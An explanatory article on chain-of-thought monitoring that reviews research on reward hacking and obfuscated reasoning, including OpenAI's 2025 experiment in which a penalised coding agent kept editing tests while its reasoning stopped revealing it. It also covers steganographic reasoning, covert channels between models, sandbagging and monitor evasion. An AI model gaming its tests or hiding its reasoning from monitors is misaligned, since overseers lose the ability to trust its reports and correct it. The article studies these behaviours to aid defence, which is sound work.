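# Training models to produce benign-looking chains of thought, and the risk of covert communication between models

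## Chains of thought, monitors and training pressure

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers. For example, a model asked to fix a program may write several pages restating the problem, guessing at the cause and rejecting that guess before it changes any code. Developers read this text, mostly with the help of other models, because a plan to cheat often appears there in plain English before the model carries it out. But training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning can remove the signs of misbehaviour without stopping it. Text that looks innocent to whoever checks it might also carry information to another model.

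### How a score changes behaviour

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a program draws one, and the text so far, including the new token, becomes the input for the next round. A reasoning model works the same way, but it writes a long stretch of working before its answer.

Developers make the chain of thought useful through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which is a program or model, gives each attempt a score that serves as the reward. For a coding task, the grader may simply run some tests and return 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become slightly more probable and those in low-scoring attempts slightly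 less. Over many rounds, whatever tended to come before a high score becomes common, including behaviour nobody wanted. For example, a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected values scores 1, just as a working program does. Earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Optimisation pressure is the push that training gives to whatever raises the reward, intended or not.

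The grader usually looks only at the result, but training also changes the reasoning, since the reasoning is part of the attempt. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares the written reasoning to a network's internal activations, since nobody supervises either one directly and training shapes both by what they contribute to a rewarded answer. The reasoning is under much less pressure than the answers to look helpful and harmless, so it may still contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

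A monitor is a model or person that reads another model's reasoning, actions or both to detect misbehaviour. It can be the same software as a grader, with the same instructions, reading the same text. The difference is that a grader's verdict is used to update the model's weights, while a monitor's verdict is used to deal with the case at hand by blocking the action, substituting a safer one or calling a human. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has several layers of monitoring, from probes on the model's activations through a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent up to a human response.

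A monitor becomes a grader when its alarms affect the model's reward during training. The model can then avoid the penalty equally well by no longer misbehaving or by no longer writing about it. The second outcome is called obfuscated reasoning, in which the chain of thought no longer reveals misbehaviour that still occurs. OpenAI produced it in a 2025 experiment with this kind of penalty.

### Why hard tasks leave a readable trace

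The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues is a joint statement by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. Its central argument starts from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. The model produces each new token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which the next pass reads in at the bottom. A calculation with more successive steps than one pass can hold must therefore use the text as working memory.

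A model that has to reason in text could still use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which leaves them with a strong habit of using language roughly as people do. Together, the two claims give what the paper calls the externalised reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. If the gravest harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of a data centre unnoticed, require long planning, then some of that planning should be readable in the chain of thought.

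These steps are not equally well supported. The one about architecture is close to a theorem. The one about language describes a tendency, which can change under training. The paper concedes that it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the architectural step. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that can run between two points a human could read. To measure it, one breaks the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs each and counts along the longest path. Adding up four numbers, for instance, takes two steps, because the two pairs can be summed at the same time. Strictly the definition asks for the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody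 knows how to find that for a real network, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is

4,370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 4,490, and the 27-billion-parameter version reaches 11,662.

Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to the computation the small model can do without producing anything a human can read. In general, a Transformer with L layers and activations of D numbers, processing a text of T tokens, has a depth of order L(log T + log D). A recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token, has a depth of order (L + T) log D, so every further token lengthens the unreadable computation. If a model has a persistent memory in a form no human can read, this depth has no bound.

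Several thousand elementary operations is a substantial number, and a bound on depth doesn't limit how cleverly a model uses it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a related measure has grown only slowly across open-weight models in recent years, which is reassuring as far as architecture goes. But models can do more with the same depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can solve without writing any reasoning, improves as base models get better at predicting text. A newer model may therefore not need written reasoning for a task that required it in an earlier one.

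### Needing to write and tending to write

Much of the reasoning that monitors read was not strictly necessary for the task. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing so, in tasks that may well have been simple enough to do this without writing out any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do it, and say that nobody knows how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. The difference matters most when a monitor finds nothing. If a model has to write out its reasoning to misbehave, clean reasoning is evidence that it did not misbehave, whereas a model that merely tends to write such reasoning out may have misbehaved without doing so.

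Instructions can also override a model's tendencies. Controllability is how well a model can shape its chain of thought when instructed to, for example by leaving out a topic. OpenAI reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. Controllability is a rough guide to whether monitoring will succeed, because the relation between the two changed with the kind of instruction and the kind of test across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026).

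A chain of thought can omit facts that influenced an answer even when the model needed that chain of thought to reach it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, choose among ten thyroid conditions based on 22 facts about a patient. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis if it had to answer at once, so it needed its reasoning to answer correctly. They then removed one fact at a time and compared how often the model was right with and without it. If the model is right in 50 of 100 runs with a fact and in 40 of 100 without it, at least 10 of the 50 correct answers depended on that fact. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%,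 but the reasoning almost never used either one openly.

A further test suggests that these facts affected the answer mostly by changing the model's written reasoning, which didn't mention them, rather than by influencing the answer at the last moment. When the researchers inserted the fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer, they got about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

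This weakens the argument from necessity, but only to a limited extent. The experiment tested a nudge, which can have a small effect at many points without ever taking up a sentence. A plan to evade security presumably takes many sentences in a row. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the suspicious content requires enough consecutive steps of its own, and earlier experiments that probably met this condition found near-perfect detection. However, Bürger and colleagues studied harmless behaviour in models of at most 31 billion parameters, and they make exceptions to their expectation, including for direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning.

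### Why the opportunity is fragile

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. A new architecture could let models reason at length in their activations instead of in text. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could gradually make the reasoning less legible, since a grader that checks only the answer doesn't reward plain English. Developers might also reward reasoning for being shorter, tidier or free of offensive content, which would teach the model what a chain of thought should look like, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its decision.

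Training can also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding pleasant answers can make the reasoning pleasant too, even if the rewards depend only on the output. This effect is called spillover. Selection across training runs can act in a similar way. If developers use a monitor to find and patch tasks that invite cheating, they remove the cheats that the reasoning revealed, while cheats that it didn't reveal remain.

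The resulting advice discourages direct training pressure on chains of thought without ruling it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. It also declines to recommend publishing them, because developers would then have a reason to sanitise them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning. Both Korbak and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum leave room for process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps, because it might make models safer in ways that are worth some loss of visibility. That visibility is already shrinking, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute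 (AISI).

### Three ways to look innocent

Suppose a coding agent has orders to make a program pass its tests, and it quietly edits the tests.

A model's chain of thought may discuss the program sensibly without mentioning the model's plan to change the tests, which it then carries out. No reader, however clever, can recover the plan from text that omits it, so the evidence has to come from the model's actions or activations.

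The chain of thought may also justify the plan. For example, it may say that the tests look outdated and that a careful engineer would update them. This reveals the action but leaves out the motive. *NEST* (2026) calls this gaslighting, meaning after-the-fact rationalisation that contains no hidden information. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rate reasoning on legibility, whether a human can follow it, and coverage, whether it contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. A fluent rationalisation could score well on both, so gaslighting can be hard to measure. They offer the ratings as a check on models' default behaviour, to be used alongside tests against deliberate evasion.

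The chain of thought may instead encode the plan. Steganography is hiding the existence of a message inside ordinary-looking content. Encoded reasoning, in the sense that goes back to *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), applies this to a model's thinking, so that the text appears to be about something else while it carries the steps of the hidden calculation. Those steps are load-bearing reasoning, meaning the model could not complete the task without writing them. This gives investigators a test that they lack in the other two cases: a paraphrase that keeps the apparent meaning may destroy the hidden steps, and then performance should drop. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) uses "encoded reasoning" only for text that is openly illegible and calls the innocent-looking kind "steganographic reasoning". The distinction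 matters because illegible text at least alerts a monitor that something is wrong.

Only the encoded text contains hidden information that a second reader could extract, though researchers and journalists sometimes describe all three cases as a model "hiding its thoughts".

### Who reads the trace

Communication needs a receiver, so a claim that models communicate through their reasoning should name one. There are several candidates.

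- The model itself, a moment later. Every token it writes becomes its own input. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* dealt with this case, and *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes it as a model passing information to its future self.
- A monitor, the reader that hidden content has to get past. Whether it does depends on the monitor: text that defeats a filter for forbidden words may be transparent to a stronger model.
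- A cooperating agent, if the system hands it the text. When one model passes information to another in a way that an overseer does not notice, the two have a covert channel. This requires more than a sender's skill, because the receiver must interpret the text in the matching way.
- A later model trained on the text. It does not have to decode anything. Training pushes its weights towards producing similar text, and its behaviour may shift along with them.

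Evidence about one of these readers does not automatically apply to another. Showing that a model can encode a calculation for its own use does not show that a different model could read it, and a successor might pick up a habit through training that no agent put there as a message.

### Scoring a monitor

Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the available evidence to tell what a model is doing. Guan and colleagues point out that it can fail because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor cannot understand it. Monitorability does not require a complete record of the model's thinking. For example, if a model multiplying long numbers skips the line "2 × 2 = 4", any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

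The usual number for it, here the monitorability score, multiplies two shares:

score = (bad cases caught ÷ all bad cases) × (good cases cleared ÷ all good cases)

Statisticians call the two factors sensitivity and specificity. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same product and calls it g-mean², because it is the square of the two factors' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 bad cases and clears 90 of 100 good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0 because it clears no good cases, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. Flagging at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25, so 0.25 is a better baseline than zero.

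Accuracy alone would hide all this, because if one case in a hundred is bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

The score also doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is. If the monitor that scored 0.72 reads 100,000 cases, 100 of them bad, it catches 80 and raises 9,990 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 126 is real. Whether that is tolerable depends on how disruptive the response to each flag is. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor prone to false alarms can still be useful where the response causes little disruption, such as having the model try again.

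Someone also has to know which cases were bad. It is feasible to determine whether an agent edited the tests, but much harder to determine why a model gave an answer. For that, researchers resort to comparing runs with and without some influence, as in the thyroid experiment. Such comparisons do not reliably identify the good cases, so Bürger and colleagues reported a score based on sensitivity alone. They acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by declaring every fact influential.

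Comparisons between runs are also noisy. One of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model's reasoning reveals sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and the score appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues went back to the samples and found that the model was hardly sandbagging any more, and that the monitor was losing points for failing to detect chance errors. The drop therefore did not show that the model had begun to conceal sandbagging. Under a stricter filter, too few valid cases remained from about step 600 onward to report a score.

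## OpenAI's 2025 experiment: penalising reasoning that a monitor flags

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported two experiments in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Both used the same monitor to look for cheating in a model's reasoning during training. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating they could check when its verdict didn't affect the reward, but ended up catching almost none when the reward depended on that verdict.

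### Reading the reasoning without grading it

The model in training was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, a relative of o1 and o3-mini. In each task, it received a code repository and had to add a feature that would make all the unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of code) pass. The model worked as an agent, alternating between reasoning, opening files and editing them, and its reward depended on the test results.

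The monitor was GPT-4o, which was weaker at programming than the agent and had not been trained for monitoring. The team instructed it to check whether the agent had edited or skipped the tests or hard-coded the answers, and they used the first version of the prompt they tried. The monitor ran during training, so it was looking for hacks that nobody knew about yet.

Two hacks spread to nearly every task. In one, the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, which the scoring counted as success. In the other, it made the testing framework skip tests. Training quickly reinforced both until the team fixed the flaws. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before any human noticed them, though the researchers think they would soon have found such a common hack.

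Normally nobody can count the hacks a monitor misses. But these two hacks left recognisable strings in the code, so a simple text search could find them afterwards. The table compares three monitors with that search over the whole training run.

| Monitor | Evidence it read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Flags that matched either hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
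| GPT-4o | actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | actions and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Letting GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions cut the share of hacks it missed from 40% to 5%. The gain was largest for early exits, presumably because a line of code that ends a program can be ordinary, whereas the agent's remark "This is unnatural but tests might pass" suggests cheating. The last column probably understates the monitors' precision, because they were looking for any kind of cheating and a correct flag on some other hack counts there as a mistake.

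A monitor can read an agent's reasoning and still miss most of its hacks. GPT-4o-mini had the same evidence as the best monitor but caught only 12% of the hacks. It often returned no verdict, so Baker and colleagues think it may have struggled more with the long instructions than with recognising a hack. GPT-4o sometimes made errors of judgement. In two published examples it noticed the hack but excused it, once because the agent had also written some working code and once because it thought the skipped tests covered optional features.

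The monitor also found hacks that worked only on particular tasks. In one case the agent decompiled a reference solution that someone had left in the files. In another it replaced parts of pandas, a data-analysis library, with dummy code, and deleted or hollowed out 19 other files until the tests passed. A text search can't show how many such hacks the monitor missed, and the researchers report only their impression that they have not found many. They also report that their monitors did less well on simple tricks, such as stock phrases that fool a model-based grader, which an agent can use without any planning in its reasoning.

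These figures come from a real training run of a frontier model, so nobody had to construct the misbehaviour. But the 95% applies only to two crude hacks, and to a model whose training did not reward or punish its chain of thought based on the monitor's verdicts.

### Putting the verdict into the reward

For the penalty experiment, the team used a less capable reasoning model and deliberately gave it a way to cheat. The agent could edit the tests and the testing framework, although the team had instructed it not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one after they restored the originals. This method doesn't detect other kinds of cheating, such as hard-coded answers, so the measured rate is a lower bound. The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time it read only the agent's reasoning, not its edits.

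A baseline agent was rewarded only for passing the tests. It soon began changing the tests, which was easier than fixing the code, and it cheated more and more as training went on. Its reasoning also became more open about the cheating. By halfway through training the monitor, which had not changed, caught nearly every case.

A second agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. It solved more tasks honestly than the baseline agent throughout training, and it cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of that cheating the monitor caught fell to nearly zero, so a developer relying only on the monitor would have thought the agent had stopped cheating.

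An example in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows how unremarkable such reasoning can look. The chain of thought discusses possible causes of a bug at length and ends with the idea of fixing the code or adapting the test. The agent then removes the failing check. The chain of thought mentions changing the test only in passing, and a monitor would have to read that mention as a plan. In the baseline agent's example, by contrast, the agent writes plainly that it is going to skip all the tests.

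Baker and colleagues describe the penalty as beneficial at low levels of optimisation and harmful at high ones. They did not vary the size of the penalty, so these levels refer to how much the model was trained under it.

The researchers located the turning point by comparing the penalised agent with a baseline agent, using the monitor only to filter finished solutions. Under this filter, an agent produces solutions until the monitor accepts one, up to a limit of 32 attempts. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the filtered baseline agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to climb quickly, while the filtered baseline agent's rate stayed low. By mid-training, the baseline agent often used all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor would accept, but a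 developer can see that failure and respond to it.

Stopping training just before the turning point would keep the gains, but only if developers could tell where that point was. The researchers could see it only because they had planted the opportunity to cheat and could measure cheating independently of the monitor. In ordinary training, the monitor may be the best measure available, and it can't show when obfuscation begins.

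### Why the penalty favours silence

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent facing hard coding tasks can behave in three ways:

- honest work, which succeeds one time in five and so earns 0.2 on average;
- an openly planned hack, which earns 1 for passing the tests minus a penalty of 1, so 0;
- a hack with no flagged reasoning, which earns 1.

At the start, the agent works honestly in 30% of attempts, hacks openly in 69% and hacks silently in 1%. A simplified training rule multiplies each share by e^reward in every round, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

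| Round | Honest work | Open hack | Silent hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| 3 | 38% | 48% | 14% |
| 5 | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | under 1% | 99% |

Training makes a behaviour more common when it earns more than the current average reward. At the start that average is only 0.07, so honest work and silent hacking both increase, and a developer who checked after three rounds would find the results encouraging. As silent hacks spread, the average rises past 0.2 and honest work starts to decline. The agent doesn't have to decide to deceive anyone for this to happen, because silent hacks already occurred occasionally and the reward made them common.

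Without the penalty, both hacks earn a reward of 1, and the same rule gives 99% open hacks after ten rounds. In this example, the penalty eventually changes what the monitor detects but hardly changes how much the agent cheats. In the real experiment, however, the penalised agent ended up cheating less than the baseline agent, presumably because honest work earned a high reward on some of the tasks.

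A better monitor would change the result. Let d be the probability that the monitor flags a hack even though the reasoning does not give it away, for instance because the monitor can see the edits. A silent hack then earns 1 − d on average, and honest work beats it when

1 − d < 0.2, which means d > 0.8.

In OpenAI's experiment d was close to zero, because the monitor saw no actions. Josh Levy made this criticism in a comment that the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses. He argues that the set-up made obfuscation the easiest option, and that an agent whose monitor also saw its actions might have found it easier to solve the task. Baker and colleagues themselves say that such simple hacks could succeed only because the monitor saw just the reasoning.

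The criticism is fair, but a monitor that sees the actions may still miss too many hacks. GPT-4o caught 60% of the two widespread hacks when it read actions alone. At that rate (d = 0.6), the silent hack in the example still earns 0.4, twice as much as honest work. A larger penalty would lower the required detection rate, but each false alarm would then take more reward from honest work.

An achievable honest solution also helps. If honest work earned a reward of 0.95 instead of 0.2, the monitor would need to flag only a little over 5% of silent hacks. But having an honest solution available is not always enough to prevent obfuscation. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the obfuscation on open models, both in programming problems that had an honest solution and in a task where only hacking earned a reward.

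Developers can also fix the flaw in the scoring that makes a hack possible. The hack then earns nothing, whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning, so no one has to penalise the reasoning. OpenAI used its monitor in the frontier run to find flaws worth patching. The researchers saw no evidence that patching only the hacks the monitor found encouraged obfuscation.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes two experiments that support the point about better monitors. FAR, a research group, rewarded models with the help of lie detectors that read their activations. Under one training method, models learned to evade detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. (The 0.8 in the example is unrelated to this figure.) Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet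 3.7 to insert backdoors, hidden weaknesses, into code without alerting monitors. When one monitor read only the output and a second also read the reasoning, the model could not use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the second monitor.

Neither experiment shows how good a monitor has to be in ordinary training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* states that understanding of how to use monitors during training is limited. It releases three environments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, hacks its reward, so that researchers can compare methods.

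### Obfuscation on unseen tasks

In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors still work on other tasks after a model's reasoning has been penalised on some. If they do, a developer might accept some obfuscation on the penalised tasks.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight models, on multiple-choice questions that came with a tempting piece of extra information. The instructions told the model to ignore this information, but the reward went to answers that followed it. There were four sets of questions:

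- exam questions with leaked but incorrect scores for the answers;
- factual questions in which the user had already stated a belief;
- choices between programs in which a faulty one passed a leaked set of tests;
- moral choices in which the worse option benefited the user.

A second part of the reward penalised the model if its reasoning revealed the hack, as judged by an overseer, another language model. Each training run used three of the four sets and left out the fourth for testing. It also included 800 ordinary exam questions to keep the model's general behaviour stable. The researchers held out each set in turn and repeated the procedure with four random seeds. They also tested every model on a fifth set, never used in training, in which users stated false and dangerous medical beliefs.

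On the training tasks, the models hacked at close to the maximum rate and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same pattern appeared on the unseen sets, including the medical one, although no grader had penalised reasoning about those subjects.

This shows that obfuscation can carry over, but not how often it does. The published curves show the clearest of the four runs. All the training tasks also marked the extra information with the same tags, so a model might just have learned not to mention anything between them. To check, the researchers wrote the information into the questions as ordinary prose. The effect persisted but was weaker and less consistent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it appeared when the unseen set was the leaked scores or the programs, but not when it was the users' factual beliefs, and the result for the moral choices diverged.

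The tasks were also artificial in ways that favour the effect. Training rewarded hacking directly, whereas in OpenAI's experiment hacking was a way to earn reward without doing the task. A model can also pick a tempting answer without reasoning about it, so the study provides little evidence about misbehaviour that requires written planning. Mitrani and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and that frontier models might behave differently. Even so, a developer that has penalised reasoning in one domain should test whether its monitors still work in others rather than assume they do.

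### The dispute over grading reasoning

Based on this experiment, OpenAI recommended that developers apply no strong optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier models, and that they treat even light pressure with "extreme caution", because it is hard to tell when a model begins to hide its intentions.

A developer that follows this advice and leaves reasoning alone gives up some performance, since the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly. Baker and colleagues call this loss a monitorability tax, which a company might accept by deploying a slightly less capable model or by spending more to run it. They list several reasons developers may be tempted to train the reasoning anyway. For example, shorter reasoning is cheaper, and reasoning that users can see has to comply with usage policies. They suggest having a separate model write a clean summary for users, so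 that the original reasoning can stay as it is.

A later OpenAI article, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, explains the idea behind leaving reasoning alone. A model that is never penalised for its chain of thought learns that it can think there freely. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gives the strictest version of the rule, which is to train only on the final output and never on the technique used to find out what the model is doing. Even this may not protect the reasoning, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found obfuscation without any reward on the reasoning itself.

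The advice conflicts with an older view in AI safety, which favoured process supervision because grading only results rewards correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning, whereas feedback on the steps can favour reasoning that people endorse. Baker and colleagues recall that the research organisation Ought called this approach "safety by construction". They do not reject process supervision, but their own penalty, which they count as a form of it, made the model harder to oversee. They suggest that developers might grade only part of the chain of thought and leave the rest ungraded for monitoring. Another risk may be that models encode their reasoning rather than omit it, as they learned to do in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*.

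The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to count monitorability as a safety feature, such as by turning down a change to the training algorithm that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. But it describes its recommendations as one consideration among many, so it leaves room for process supervision. This is reasonable if supervising the reasoning steps prevents more misbehaviour than it hides. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show whether this is true in general, because it tested only one kind of feedback, a penalty for visible signs of cheating, in tasks that still rewarded cheating.

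In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) try to predict which kinds of feedback do harm. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the text of the reasoning, then ask whether one text can satisfy both.

- The two parts are in conflict if text that scores well cannot describe the thinking needed for a rewarded output. OpenAI's penalty is the standard example, because the tests rewarded a hack that the reasoning was not allowed to mention.
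- They are orthogonal if some text can score well and still describe that thinking. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, since a model can announce a hack in capitals.
- They are aligned if writing text that scores well makes the model do work that improves its output, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a derivation.

The framework predicts that monitorability decreases with conflicting rewards, stays the same with orthogonal ones and improves with aligned ones. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on two constructed tasks, placing backdoors in code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability dropped sharply under the conflicting rewards and remained high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to satisfy, which may explain why some earlier experiments failed to produce obfuscation.

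The framework narrows the dispute considerably. Rewarding sound steps in a proof and penalising thoughts about cheating are both process supervision, but only the penalty gives a model an incentive to leave out what it is doing. To apply the framework, a developer has to know which behaviour the output reward actually reinforces. A penalty on thoughts about cheating would do no harm if cheating never raised that reward, but developers add such a penalty because they suspect that it sometimes does. The framework is also mainly about reasoning that a model needs to complete a task, whereas the hacks in OpenAI's penalty experiment were simple enough to carry out without such reasoning.

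Some researchers object to treating reasoning as special. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda's argument that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers already do this with outputs, so he thinks whether they may do it with reasoning or activations should depend on evidence. Bronson Schoen replies that the important thing is to keep a detector that played no part in training. Developers who train only on outputs can still check the reasoning, but if they train on the reasoning too, they need something else they trust, and Schoen doubts that companies would wait until they had it.

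The essay also retells Matt MacDermott's arithmetic argument for keeping a detector out of training. Suppose only 10 of every 100 training recipes produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards every model that fails keeps 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models, so half are aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and the test is easy to circumvent, nearly all of them pass but still only about 10% are aligned. OpenAI's comparison of the filter and the penalty had a similar result once the penalised agent had trained for long enough.

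*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* analyses when training on a monitor's findings is worth the risk. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor can catch and strong schemers that it cannot. Suppose, with invented figures, that their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training eliminates the weak schemers and changes nothing else, their 30% is shared proportionally between the other two groups, which raises the chance of an aligned model to 86% but also raises the chance of a strong schemer to 14%.

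Training may also favour aligned models over strong schemers. If it multiplies the ratio between them by R, the probability of a strong schemer becomes S / (S + R·A). This is no higher than before only if

R ≥ 1 + W/A,

which is 1.5 with these figures. The more misbehaviour the monitor can see, the larger W is, and the better the training has to generalise before it makes sense to use the monitor's findings in this way. That is awkward, because a developer is most tempted to train against a monitor when it keeps raising alarms.

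No one knows how to measure R well. The essay suggests training against some monitors and checking with others that fail in different ways. One commenter replies that there are not yet enough independent monitors for this, and that companies have an incentive to declare success once the reasoning looks clean. Another thinks a blanket ban would go too far. This commenter would train on the cases a monitor finds when the failures are frequent but individually do little harm, such as sandbagging, partly because doing so would let researchers rely on the model for safety work.

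## Penalising only the answer can still change the reasoning

Developers who follow OpenAI's advice can still discourage bad behaviour by grading a model's outputs but not its chain of thought. Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues tested this approach in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (November 2025, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR). They penalised models for mentioning certain things in their outputs and did not grade the reasoning. The models stopped mentioning those things in their reasoning too, and in some tasks they kept doing what they no longer mentioned.

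### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

One cause of this spillover is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the output. A model that learns not to mention something in its answers may learn not to mention it anywhere. A forum post, *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique*, predicted this before the experiments, arguing that a model penalised for writing the number 5 in its outputs would also avoid 5 in its reasoning, even where it would help with the maths. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover, after the parameters (weights) that the reasoning and output share.

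The other cause is the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. Let q be the task, c the chain of thought and o the output. The model writes c with probability p(c | q) and then o with probability p(o | q, c). If the output earns the reward r(o), a basic training step moves the weights in the direction

r(o) · [∇ log p(c | q) + ∇ log p(o | q, c)]

The symbol ∇ (the gradient) is the change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. The first term in the brackets makes this chain of thought more probable, and the second does the same for the output. The reward multiplies both terms, although the grader read only the output. Without the first term, reasoning that led to a correct answer would get no credit.

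More elaborate algorithms share this property. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) describes one that subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward. It still multiplies the gradient of every token in an attempt, in both the reasoning and the output, by the same number.

In an example with invented numbers, a model solves a task by looking up a stored answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 1 if the output mentions the look-up. The output mentions it 80% of the time when the reasoning discusses it and 20% of the time when the reasoning omits it. The average reward is therefore 0.2 for reasoning that discusses the look-up and 0.8 for reasoning that omits it. Under the simplified training rule from the earlier penalty example, reasoning that omits the look-up grows from 10% of attempts to 69% after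 five rounds and 98% after ten.

Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover, because the output is conditioned on the reasoning before it. The pressure lasts only while the reasoning affects what the output mentions. If the model learned to leave the look-up out of its answers regardless of its reasoning, it would earn 1 whether or not the reasoning mentioned the look-up, and this mechanism would stop favouring reasoning that omits it.

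### Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning

The two causes need different remedies. Write r_task for the reward for solving the task, r_pen for the penalty (a negative number or zero), and g_c and g_o for the gradients of the reasoning and the output. The training step is then the sum of four products:

r_task·g_c + r_task·g_o + r_pen·g_c + r_pen·g_o

Conditional spillover comes from the product r_pen·g_c. A method called reward targeting removes this product by applying the task reward to every token but the penalty only to the output tokens. The grader must therefore report the task reward and the penalty separately. A single overall rating from a user, which may mix correctness with tone, would not be enough.

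Reward targeting keeps the term r_pen·g_o because its purpose is to change the output. But if one model writes both the reasoning and the output with the same weights, this term can still change the reasoning. The researchers therefore use a second method, mind & face, which uses two models. The mind writes the chain of thought and stops, then the face reads it and writes the output. Training updates the mind's weights using the reasoning tokens and the face's weights using the output tokens, so a habit the face learns does not directly affect the mind.

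Mind & face alone doesn't stop conditional spillover, because the mind still loses reward when its reasoning leads the face to write something the grader penalises. When both methods are used, the mind's training step is r_task·g_c, so it is rewarded only for helping to solve the task, not for making the output look good.

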